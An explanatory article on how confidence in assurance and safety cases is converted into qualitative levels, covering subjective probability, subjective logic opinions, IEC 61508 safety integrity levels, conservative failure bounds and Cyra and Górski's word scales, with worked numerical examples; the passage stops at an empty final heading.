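# Turning Numerical Confidence into Words: How Assurance Judgements Are Put on Qualitative Scales and How Readers Understand Them

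## Confidence in a claim and what happens when it becomes a level

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. They write safety cases for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants, cars and medical devices, and some researchers now want the developers of the most advanced AI models to write them too. An assessor judges how far to believe the case, and usually has to report that judgement to somebody who will not read the whole argument. The judgement may be a number, such as 0.93, but the other person more often receives a word or a grade, such as "high" or "level 2". Safety engineers, intelligence analysts, climate scientists and forensic scientists have built scales for converting numbers into words or grades, and experimenters have tested what readers take the words to mean.

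The argument has a claim at the top, a statement that is either true or false. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), the top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two smaller claims support it: that the model would give attackers no real help with conventional cyberattacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these is split into smaller claims until a test result or an analysis can bear on them directly. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, takes its definition of an assurance case from an international standard. That definition also requires the case to state its assumptions and be open to audit.

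The developer normally writes the case. SCSC's list of readers includes the operators who will receive the system, the certification bodies, auditors and regulators who assess it, and the members of the public it affects. Readers use the case to decide whether to deploy the system, whether to gather more evidence and when to retire it. Barrett and colleagues divide the readers who need to know about confidence into safety engineers and auditors, who can follow the technical argument, and executives at the developer or a regulator, who must approve or reject deployment and may have little technical background.

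Few executives will read the full argument. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) found that six published cases contained an average of 370 claims, pieces of evidence and recorded doubts, and the largest had 503. Even someone who read a whole case would still need to know how sure the assessor is, because the evidence rarely settles the matter. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) give the example of a software component whose makers claim that it fails less than once in every thousand times it is called upon. Testing and code analysis can make that claim more believable, but they will rarely remove all doubt.

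### Confidence as a probability

Confidence is the degree to which an assessor believes a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers call this a subjective probability, and it need not match any frequency in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's classic definition, which is based on a fair price. If a ticket pays £1 when the claim is true and nothing when it is false, an assessor whose confidence is 0.93 regards 93 pence as the fair price and would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for that amount.

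Someone who pays 70 pence for a ticket worth £1 if a claim is true, and 50 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it is false, loses 20 pence whatever happens. Philosophers use guaranteed losses like this to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, so that confidence in a claim and confidence in its negation add up to 1. These rules don't determine a single correct number, so two competent assessors can read the same test report and arrive at 0.93 and 0.80 without either breaking a rule. One way to check someone's confidence against outcomes is to see whether about nine in ten of the claims they held at 0.9 turned out true. A weather forecaster collects enough outcomes for this check within months, but an assessor of reactor protection systems may never have enough.

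The betting picture fails when a single number cannot express a person's opinion. For example, the person may refuse to name a price, or may be willing to buy only at 40 pence or less and sell only at 70 pence or more.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability cannot express "I don't know", as Jøsang (2007) points out in *Probabilistic Logic under Uncertainty*. Giving an event a probability of 0.5 means expecting it to happen half the time, which is quite informative. Jøsang's system, subjective logic, therefore splits the judgement into three amounts that sum to 1: belief (support for the claim), disbelief (support against it) and uncertainty (what the evidence leaves undecided). A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability the assessor would give the claim before seeing any evidence, often 0.5 for a claim that is simply true or false. Together, the four numbers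 are called an opinion.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the standard recipe for getting the three amounts from evidence. With *r* items in favour of the claim and *s* against it:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight that sets how fast uncertainty shrinks as evidence comes in. To turn an opinion back into a single probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. The table works through some invented cases, all with a base rate of 0.5.

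| Items for | Items against | (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) | As one number | After one more item in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 49 | 49 | (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | (0.80, 0, 0.20) | 0.90 | 0.91 |

As balanced evidence accumulates, the triple approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0). That opinion and (0, 0, 1) both come out as 0.5, although an assessor with the first has a lot of conflicting evidence and an assessor with the second has none. The difference matters to a decision-maker because, as the last column shows, a single favourable result moves the number a long way when there is no evidence, so another test is worth running. After 98 evenly split results, one more favourable result barely changes the number. The recipe treats evidence as countable items, which suits test runs better than it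 suits an expert's review of a design.

People react to this difference even when the single number is the same. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) describes a well-known experiment by Daniel Ellsberg in which participants could bet on a draw from either of two urns of 100 balls. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unknown mix. Since participants had no reason to favour either colour, a bet on red was worth the same from both urns, but they consistently preferred the urn with the known mix.

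The triple also clears up an ambiguity in the word "confidence". Under the definition above, a confidence of 0 means the assessor is certain the claim is false. For Barrett and colleagues, it means the argument does not adequately support the claim, which might still be true. In Jøsang's terms, their zero covers both (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

### A probability inside the claim

Many claims contain a probability. "This component fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand" is either true or false, and an assessor can be more or less sure of it. The component's probability of failure and the assessor's confidence in the claim are therefore different quantities.

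Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. Their past predictions of sun were wrong one time in 20, and there is reason to think that this rate will hold, so they can say that they are "95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and it would still do so if the forecast itself contained a percentage, such as a 70% chance of rain. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same distinction between uncertainty about how a system will behave and uncertainty in the process of assessing it, and they think that assessors have long neglected the second.

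The two numbers trade off against each other. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of both, without specifying its form. A developer can make a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept low confidence in it. Or the developer can make a weaker claim, such as that the chance of harm above a stated cost is no more than some percentage, and support it well. An executive who hears only the confidence cannot tell which kind of claim the developer has made.

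Doubt about a claim is different from the probability that the system will fail. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, imagine a non-expert who confuses the two and, on hearing that confidence in a case is 0.93, objects that the system has a 0.07 probability of failure. The 0.07 is the assessor's doubt that the claim is true. If the claim is that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, and that claim is false, the system might fail once in 900 demands or once in ten.

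The misreading is still not absurd, because it sits close to a worst case that Bloomfield and colleagues worked out. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the probability of failure on demand is below *y*, and will say nothing further. The most pessimistic way to fill in the rest is to put the failure probability at *y* if the claim is true and at 1, certain failure, if it is false. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then at most

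(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With *x* = 0.07 and *y* = 0.001 this comes to 0.07093, close to the misreading's 0.07. That result depends entirely on the assumption that a system which misses its target fails every time. If a false claim meant a failure probability of 0.01 instead, the sum would be 0.93 × 0.001 + 0.07 × 0.01 = 0.00163, about one failure in 600 demands. The misreading can also understate the risk, because "system failure" does not specify a period. A component with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 on each demand, independent of the others, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand demands, however confident the assessor is.

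### Turning the number into a level

Diemert and Weber raise a second problem with the bare number. If 0.93 is acceptable, why not 0.92, or 0.94? One response is to report a level instead.

A mapping, in the sense needed here, is a function that takes each number between 0 and 1 to one label from a short ordered list. The range of numbers that share a label is a band, and the number at which one band ends is a cut-point. Take an invented scale with cut-points at 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95:

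- below 0.50: "low"
- from 0.50 up to 0.80: "medium"
- from 0.80 up to 0.95: "high"
- 0.95 and above: "very high"

Confidences of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 are all "high" on this scale, so nobody has to justify choosing 0.93 over the other two. At the edge of the band, though, someone still has to explain why "very high" starts at 0.95.

Converting confidence to a level can give quite different values the same label. Confidences of 0.81 and 0.94 are both "high", although the assessor's doubt is about three times as large in the first case (0.19) as in the second (0.06). The differences in doubt can be even larger near the top of the scale, where critical systems ought to be. Both 0.95 and 0.9999 are "very high", but the doubt differs by a factor of 500. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this "range compression". A risk matrix is a table that combines a rating for how often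 something happens with a rating for how bad it is. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%, and that it can even give the smaller risk the higher rating. Mapping a single confidence value to a level avoids this last error, because a higher confidence never gets a lower label.

Nearly equal values can get different labels. Confidence of 0.79 is "medium", while 0.80 is "high". No assessor can judge belief to the nearest hundredth, but a regulator who insists on "high" would reject the first case and accept the second. Adding more bands makes the values within each band more alike, but it also creates more cut-points that a judgement can fall close to.

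Assessors who start with separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty usually lose information before they apply any cut-points. If they first combine the three amounts into one number, an assessor with balanced evidence and an assessor with no evidence both report 0.5, which is "medium" here. The scale needs a second word, describing the state of the evidence, to distinguish these two cases.

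### What the reader does with the word

A reader who receives "high" has to work back from the word to some idea of a number, but can't recover the writer's exact number because the writer's mapping gives many numbers the same word. A published key to the invented scale would let the reader narrow it to somewhere from 0.80 up to 0.95, but a reader without the key supplies their own mapping.

Bodenberger and Thommes measured how far those private mappings differ. They gave 149 participants in the UK five probability phrases without a key and later asked what percentage each one meant. The researchers intended "likely" to mean 75%. The average answer was 69%, but individual answers ranged from 25% to 100%. For "virtually certain", the intended value was 99% and the average answer was 92%, which raises the implied doubt from 1% to 8%. A few very low answers explain some of that gap, since the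 median was 95%.

Bodenberger and Thommes cite several earlier studies in which senders preferred words and receivers preferred numbers. One attraction of a vague word for senders is that it damages their credibility less when the forecast turns out wrong.

Wording can still affect readers who translate a phrase correctly. Before asking for percentages, Bodenberger and Thommes had participants set the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket whose chance of winning 200 pence was described in words. Another 51 people did the same task with percentages. People who translated "likely" as close to the intended 75% set a price about 23 pence lower than the group that saw "75%". The gap was about 14 pence between "about as likely as not" and "50%", and there was no clear difference for the other three phrases. The researchers attribute the gaps to a dislike of ambiguity, as with Ellsberg's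 urns, because readers could not know that their translation was right. The sizes of the gaps are rough because the comparison group had only 51 people.

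## Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

Engineers who design protective equipment already use a scale whose levels have published definitions. It comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety equipment with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as the automatic shut-off on a gas pipeline. The scale has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the most demanding. The current edition of the standard dates from 2010, and the next is expected in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*, a page by The 61508 Association, an industry group.

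### Four bands of failure probability

A SIL describes one safety function, such as "close the valve when the pressure gets too high". It does not describe a whole system or any part of one, as an IEC text in Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* points out. Many safety functions sit idle until something goes wrong. For these, the standard uses the average probability that the function fails when a demand arrives. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the bands:

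| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

Each band includes its lower probability but not its upper one, so a function with a failure probability of exactly 0.01 is SIL 1. For comparison, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, typically assumes that a human operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten, and regards one in a hundred as the best achievable. A separate table for functions in frequent or continuous use gives the bands in dangerous failures per hour. In that table, SIL 4 means between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion.

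The failure targets of two functions at the same level can differ by a factor of ten at most. The top band of the invented confidence scale in the previous section was wider, covering doubts that differed by a factor of 500. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, keeps SIL 4's lower limit of 0.00001 as the lowest target for a single system, on the grounds that complex systems cannot currently achieve a lower one.

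Engineers work out the level a function needs from the accident rate that can be tolerated. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the accident rate as the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. Suppose that pressure in a plant rises dangerously once every five years, and that the owners will tolerate a burst once in 1,000 years. The shut-off may then fail on at most 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005 of demands, which calls for SIL 2.

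The 61508 Association works through a real design of this type, with three pressure sensors, electronics that act when two of them agree, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. With published failure rates and a yearly test, the failure probability is 0.00129. A more cautious allowance for faults that disable several sensors at once raises it to 0.00140. If the yearly tests also miss between 2% and 15% of hidden faults, depending on the part, it rises to 0.00339. All three probabilities fall within SIL 2, although the last is 2.6 times the first.

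### A target and a set of working methods

The calculation above covers random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks or a sensor that burns out. It leaves out mistakes in the design and software, which engineers call systematic faults. A program with such a fault fails whenever the same circumstances recur, and component failure rates don't help predict how often that will happen.

IEC 61508 deals with systematic faults by prescribing how developers should work. According to Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, developers analyse the hazards, define safety functions that reduce the risk, give each function a SIL, and then build and check the software with the rigour that SIL requires. Depending on the SIL, the standard advises against a development technique, is neutral about it, recommends it or highly recommends it. A developer who skips a highly recommended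 technique must justify the decision to an assessor.

A SIL is both a target for the failure probability and a set of requirements for how the work is done. The draft of the next edition states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but allows developers to claim they have achieved the target if they have met all the standard's requirements. One team may therefore write "SIL 2" because it calculated a failure probability of 0.003, and another because it followed the SIL 2 rules.

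Aircraft and car makers use levels in a similar way:

| Standard | Field | Levels, from least to most demanding | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety equipment in general | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | The risk reduction the function must provide |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | E to A | The effect of a failure, from none on safety (E) to multiple deaths (A) |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | A to D | The severity and likelihood of harm, and the effect on control of the vehicle |

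All three standards use the level to decide how rigorous the development must be. Of the three definitions that Graydon quotes, only the one from IEC 61508 includes a failure rate, so a reader cannot look up a rate for "level B" as they can for an IEC 61508 level. The letters are also ranked differently across industries, with level A the strictest for aircraft and the most lenient for cars.

Graydon finds that a SIL can stand for the confidence people need in the safety of the whole system, the confidence they need in one component, or, roughly, the confidence that the evidence provides. The first two are requirements and the third is a finding, but engineers write all three the same way, for example as "SIL 2".

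### How sure is the assessor of "SIL 2"?

The claim "this function is SIL 2 or better" is about the function's probability of failure, and an assessor can hold it with more or less confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues show how much can depend on that confidence, which the claim leaves out. In their example, an assessor thinks the most likely failure probability is 0.003, near the middle of the SIL 2 band on a logarithmic scale, but spreads some belief over other values.

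The spread is unlikely to be symmetrical. A failure probability cannot fall below zero, but it could easily be several times higher than the best guess. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore use a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve when each step along the axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount and has a long tail of high values on an ordinary axis. Two parameters fix its shape, μ for location and σ for spread:

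- most likely value = exp(μ − σ²)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

The mean divided by the most likely value is exp(1.5σ²). For a most likely value of 0.003 and a mean of 0.01, this ratio is 3.33, so σ is about 0.896 and μ about −5.006. The confidence that the function is SIL 2 or better is the share of the distribution below 0.01, which is Φ((ln 0.01 − μ)/σ) = Φ(0.448), or 67%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

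The most likely value is well within SIL 2, but the mean is exactly on the boundary, where SIL 1 begins. A risk calculation should use the mean, because it is the assessor's probability that the function will fail on the next demand. An assessor who thought 0.001 and 0.019 equally likely would also have to put that probability at 0.01. In the invented plant, the most likely value implies a burst about once in 1,700 years. The mean implies one every 500 years, which is twice the rate the owners will tolerate.

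Every row of the table has the same most likely value, 0.003, but a different spread. The means in the first two rows come from curves in the paper, and the third row extends the calculation to a less certain assessor.

| Spread (σ) | Mean | Confidence in SIL 2 or better | Confidence in SIL 1 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.004 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 1.24 | 0.030 | 39% | 94% |

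Anyone who reports only the best guess would write "SIL 2" in every row. Both "SIL 2 with 67% confidence" and "SIL 1 with 99.9% confidence" accurately describe the middle row. This fits a rule of thumb among safety assessors, who treat a function as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2 but the doubts are substantial.

The standard gives little help in choosing between the two descriptions. Bloomfield and colleagues found that its first edition required 70% confidence in hardware failure data but did not mention confidence in the part on software. If the most likely value is 0.003, 70% confidence in SIL 2 gives a mean of 0.0092, barely inside the band.

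The exact percentages depend on the assumption of a lognormal curve, which reactor safety studies often use. Bloomfield and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of the work with another lopsided curve. They also ran a small experiment in which twelve experts heard a presentation about a safety function, asked for more information, saw everything the others had asked for, and discussed their judgements. Three doubters gave the system a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it was SIL 2 or better, but their beliefs still implied a failure probability of 0.01.

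This can happen because a small amount of belief in a high failure rate can raise the mean a lot. If someone puts 90% of their belief on 0.002 and 10% on 0.08, the mean is 0.0098. The experiment makes the lopsided curve more believable, but twelve people judging one system can't establish how experts in general think. The experiment also can't settle whether the doubters were right, because nobody knew the system's true failure rate.

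### The worst case when there is no curve

Few experts can express their beliefs about the failure probability as a full distribution. Many will say only that they have confidence 1 − *x* that the failure probability is at most *y*.

As the previous section explained, the worst case puts the failure probability at *y* if the expert is right and at 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

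(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With 67% confidence in SIL 2 or better, *x* is 0.33 and *y* is 0.01, so the bound gives a worst case of about one failure in three demands. The lognormal curve fitted to the same statement gives one in a hundred. The difference depends on how badly the function might perform if it misses SIL 2, which the expert's statement does not address.

Assessors sometimes reason that if they are very sure of 0.0001, they can safely claim 0.001. The bound shows how sure they have to be. To support a target *t* with a stronger claim *y*, the doubt must satisfy *x* ≤ (*t* − *y*)/(1 − *y*). For *t* = 0.001 and *y* = 0.0001, this is 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.0009, so the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. The same calculation for each level, with a claim ten times stronger than the target, gives:

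| Level to support | Target | Stronger claim | Confidence needed in the stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90.9% |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 99.10% |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 99.91% |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 99.991% |

The doubt can never be larger than the target, however strong the claim. Even an assessor who believes that the system is perfect needs 99.9% confidence in its perfection to support a target of 0.001. For a target of 0.00001, the confidence would have to exceed 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a real expert would claim that much confidence or that anyone would believe it.

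An assessor can reduce the confidence needed by ruling out the extreme case. If the assessor is certain that a claim of 0.0001 is wrong by at most a factor of 100, the worst possible failure probability falls from 1 to 0.01, and the confidence needed to support 0.001 drops from 99.91% to 90.9%. However, the assessor then has to justify the factor of 100.

Testing is a more convincing way to lower the upper bound on the expected failure probability, because a system that failed every time would fail its first test. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give the example of an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. Before any tests, the bound is 0.010495. After 50 demands without a failure, it is 0.000573, about 18 times lower. Further successes bring it closer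 to 0.0005 but never below, unless the expert initially gave some probability to the system having no faults. The calculation requires that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure.

Bishop and colleagues describe how this kind of reasoning arose in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The reactor's shutdown software was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, and the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence. At the time of the decision, though, nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident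 they needed to be.

### Arguments over graded levels

The main argument for levels is that they save effort. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) defend asking for less evidence and rigour where a failure would matter less. The amount of testing needed can rise steeply from one level to the next. By a standard calculation that Bishop and colleagues cite, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The same confidence in SIL 2 takes about 460 demands, and in SIL 4 about 46,000. A plant that held every minor function to the SIL 4 standard would spend most of its effort on the functions whose failure matters least.

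A small set of labels also gives people a common vocabulary. A plant owner can put "SIL 2" in a contract, the designer can look up the methods for that level, and an assessor can check the work against the same list. Graydon accepts that engineers have used levels this way for decades, but knows of little evidence that all the uses are valid. He mentions anecdotes about developers shopping for lenient assessors. He warns that a level earned in one industry may mean little in another, because the standards disagree even on what "safety" and "fault" mean.

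Some of the arithmetic done with levels is also doubtful. IEC 61508 allows developers to combine two independent SIL 2 versions of a function and count the pair as SIL 3, but Graydon knows of no evidence that this holds wherever engineers apply it. If each version fails on one demand in 200 and the failures are fully independent, both fail on one demand in 40,000, which is SIL 4. If one failure in ten disables both versions at once, both fail on about one demand in 1,900, which is SIL 3. If the share of common failures were large enough, the pair would remain at SIL 2.

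A more basic objection is to inferring a failure rate from good working methods. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that nobody has properly validated or calibrated judgements of SIL that rest on compliance with a standard. They suggest reducing such a claim by two levels or more, so that a team whose case for SIL 3 rests mainly on having followed the rules could claim SIL 1 at most. In its draft, the IEC defends the rules as the product of practical experience in industry. It also separates the SIL that a function requires from the "systematic capability" that its developers have achieved, which at least stops one label from covering both.

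Experience is a fair reason to expect fewer faults from a disciplined team, but it does not show that SIL 3 methods produce software that fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. That link is hard to defend because the draft itself states that systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. The two-level discount is also a judgement, and Bloomfield and colleagues offer no failure records to support it. Operating experience and realistic tests are better grounds for a numerical claim. For the highest levels, however, the testing needed may be impractical, and following the rules may be the best evidence available.

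The other serious complaint is that engineers quote levels without stating any confidence in them. One remedy is to require confidence. A British study group on safety-critical computers, whose chair co-wrote the 2011 paper, discussed a principle that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", alongside the existing rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted the principle by 2011, but by then Britain's nuclear safety principles required a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software, and a British defence standard gave guidance on high, medium and low confidence.

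Adding a number does not guarantee that doubts reach the person who decides. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers expressed serious concerns in words about how the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, would perform in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. The engineers doubted whether the estimates could be trusted in those conditions, but the estimates did not reflect that doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby still favour numbers, provided that assessors first examine the argument and the objections to it. A report of "SIL 2, 90% confidence" would need the same care. If the remaining 10% is mostly worry about cold weather, the person approving a winter launch needs to know that.

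## Belief and uncertainty as words in the Visual Assessment of Arguments

When an assessor reports 90% confidence, the other 10% may be evidence that the claim is false or evidence that nobody has gathered yet. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, distinguish the two with a pair of words, one for the direction of the evidence and one for how complete it is. They designed their method, the Visual Assessment of Arguments, to measure how convincing an argument is and to communicate the result to people who can't study the argument themselves. They first described it in a conference paper, *Expert assessment of arguments* (2008), and by 2011 they had used it in two EU-funded projects on arguments about patient safety, privacy and security.

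### A decision and the confidence in it

The first word is a decision about the claim: "acceptable", "tolerable", "opposable" or "rejectable". The second gives the assessor's confidence in that decision on a six-step scale, which runs from "lack of confidence" through "very low", "low", "high" and "very high" confidence to "for sure". A full assessment combines the two, as in "with high confidence tolerable".

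Cyra and Górski define the words using two quantities from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence in which some support can remain uncommitted. Belief, written Bel, is the amount of support that the evidence gives a claim directly. Plausibility, written Pl, is the highest value that belief could reach if more evidence came in. In terms of the triple of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, Bel is the belief and Pl is the belief plus the uncertainty, so 1 − Pl is the disbelief. The two scales are then:

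- Conf = Bel + 1 − Pl
- Dec = Bel / (Bel + 1 − Pl)

Conf is belief plus disbelief, or 1 minus the uncertainty. It measures how far the evidence settles the question in either direction, which is not what "confidence" means in the earlier sections. An assessor who is certain that a claim is false has zero confidence in the claim, but the assessment is "for sure rejectable" and Conf is 1. Dec is belief divided by Conf, so it measures how much of the settled part favours the claim.

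To get from numbers to words, Cyra and Górski space the words of each scale evenly between 0 and 1 and choose the nearest one. This fixes the bands, although they do not list them:

| Scale | Word | Value | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | for sure | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Confidence | very high | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Confidence | high | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Confidence | low | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
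| Confidence | very low | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Confidence | lack of confidence | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Decision | acceptable | 1 | 0.833 to 1 |
| Decision | tolerable | 0.667 | 0.5 to 0.833 |
| Decision | opposable | 0.333 | 0.167 to 0.5 |
| Decision | rejectable | 0 | 0 to 0.167 |

For example, an assessor might have belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2. Conf is then 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is exactly the value for "very high". Dec is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, which is closer to 1 than to 0.667, so the assessment is "with very high confidence acceptable".

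With (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), Conf is 0.6, or "high", but Dec is 0.5/0.6 = 0.833, exactly halfway between "tolerable" and "acceptable", so the nearest-word rule can't be used to choose between them. Moving 0.01 from disbelief to belief makes the claim "acceptable", and the opposite change makes it "tolerable". A decision-maker may treat those two words very differently.

Evenly balanced evidence always produces a tie of this kind, because the decision scale has no middle word. An assessor with the opinion (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has very high confidence, but the decision lies halfway between "opposable" and "tolerable". The pair of words still distinguishes this assessor from one with no evidence, whose assessment is "lack of confidence".

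The words at the ends of the scales can mislead. An opinion of (0.76, 0.15, 0.09) has a Conf of 0.91 and a Dec of 0.835, so it is translated as "for sure acceptable". But with a base rate of 0.5, the claim's probability is only about 0.8, and few readers would guess that "for sure acceptable" could leave a one-in-five chance that the claim is false.

### From a grid to a triangle

Four decisions and six degrees of confidence make a grid of 24 assessments. Three of them are redundant. With no evidence, there is no reason to prefer "acceptable" to "rejectable", and the formulas for converting the words back into numbers agree:

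- Bel = Conf × Dec
- Pl = 1 − Conf × (1 − Dec)

If Conf is 0, then Bel is 0 and Pl is 1 for any value of Dec, so all four decisions become the same opinion, (0, 0, 1). Merging them into one point leaves 21 assessments and turns the grid into a triangle, with "lack of confidence" (complete uncertainty) at the top, "for sure rejectable" (complete disbelief) at the bottom left and "for sure acceptable" (complete belief) at the bottom right. Jøsang had already drawn opinions in subjective logic as points in a triangle with the same corners, and Cyra and Górski placed their words on his triangle.

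The sides of the triangle get closer together as confidence falls, so the decision makes less difference to the opinion. "With very low confidence acceptable" is the opinion (0.2, 0, 0.8) and "with very low confidence rejectable" is (0, 0.2, 0.8). These opinions are much closer together than the two bottom corners, although the words "acceptable" and "rejectable" are just as opposed in meaning.

An assessor can choose the words from two menus or drag a marker across the triangle on a screen, while bars show the belief, disbelief and uncertainty at that point. Cyra and Górski recommend making the decision first, by comparing the evidence for and against, and then asking how much more evidence it would take to be sure. One of their examples is the claim that the medical devices supplying data to a system that gives patients personal health advice comply with a European directive. If the evidence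 shows compliance but formal certification has not taken place, they assess the claim as "with very high confidence acceptable". If the devices meet most of the requirements but fail a significant one, and the evidence is substantial but incomplete, they assess it as "with high confidence opposable".

### Combining the words

Assessors directly judge only the facts, assumptions and warrants at the bottom of the argument. A warrant is a statement of why a set of premises justifies a claim. Software then calculates assessments for the higher claims, using a rule that depends on how the premises support the claim. The argument's developer chooses the rule for each step.

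| Type of step | When it applies | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Each argument supports the whole claim independently | Rises when the arguments agree |
| Complementary | Each premise covers part of the claim | Weighted average for the premises, times belief in the warrant |
| Necessary and sufficient | The claim is true if every premise is true, and false if any is false | Product for the premises and the warrant |
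| Sufficient | The claim is true if every premise is true, but one false premise proves nothing | The same product, with disbelief always 0 |

For two alternative arguments, the rule is

Bel = Bel₁Bel₂ + Bel₁(Pl₂ − Bel₂) + Bel₂(Pl₁ − Bel₁).

The first term covers the case where both arguments support the claim, and the other two cover the cases where one supports it and the other is uncertain. If both arguments are "with high confidence acceptable", each with belief 0.6, no disbelief and uncertainty 0.4, the belief in the claim is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. The nearest confidence word is "very high", one step above that of either argument. A third argument of the same strength would raise the belief to 0.936, which corresponds to "for sure".

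The increase depends on the arguments being independent. If both rely on the same test report, the second adds little, and 0.6 would be more accurate. Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, warns of a similar error when combining the opinions of two advisers who both got them from the same person, because that person is counted twice. The words "high" and "high" on a report would not show this double counting.

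The words also hide differences that affect the result. Two arguments with belief 0.51 are each "high", and together they give 0.76, which is "very high". Two arguments with belief 0.69 are also each "high", but together they give 0.904, which is "for sure". So a reader who has only the words for the two arguments can't work out the word for the claim.

Contradictory arguments cause a different difficulty. Cyra and Górski write that when one argument supports acceptance and the other supports rejection with equal confidence, the result is "lack of confidence". That is true if both are "for sure", but if both are "with high confidence", their formula with evenly spaced words gives belief 0.24, disbelief 0.24 and uncertainty 0.52. Conf is then 0.48, which is "low", and the decision is another tie.

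The rule counts conflict between arguments as uncertainty, so two conclusive arguments that contradict each other produce (0, 0, 1), or "lack of confidence", the same result as having no arguments at all. Someone receiving this assessment might ask for more evidence when they first need to find out which of the two arguments is wrong.

When every premise in a step is necessary, doubts about the premises accumulate. If two premises are both "with low confidence rejectable", each has disbelief 0.4 and plausibility 0.6. With a certain warrant, the claim's disbelief is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, or "with high confidence rejectable". The sufficient rule avoids this because it never assigns disbelief to the claim. Cyra and Górski use it where a device's compliance with the directive is the reason to trust its readings, because a non-compliant device might still give correct readings.

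### Fitting the numbers to students' judgements

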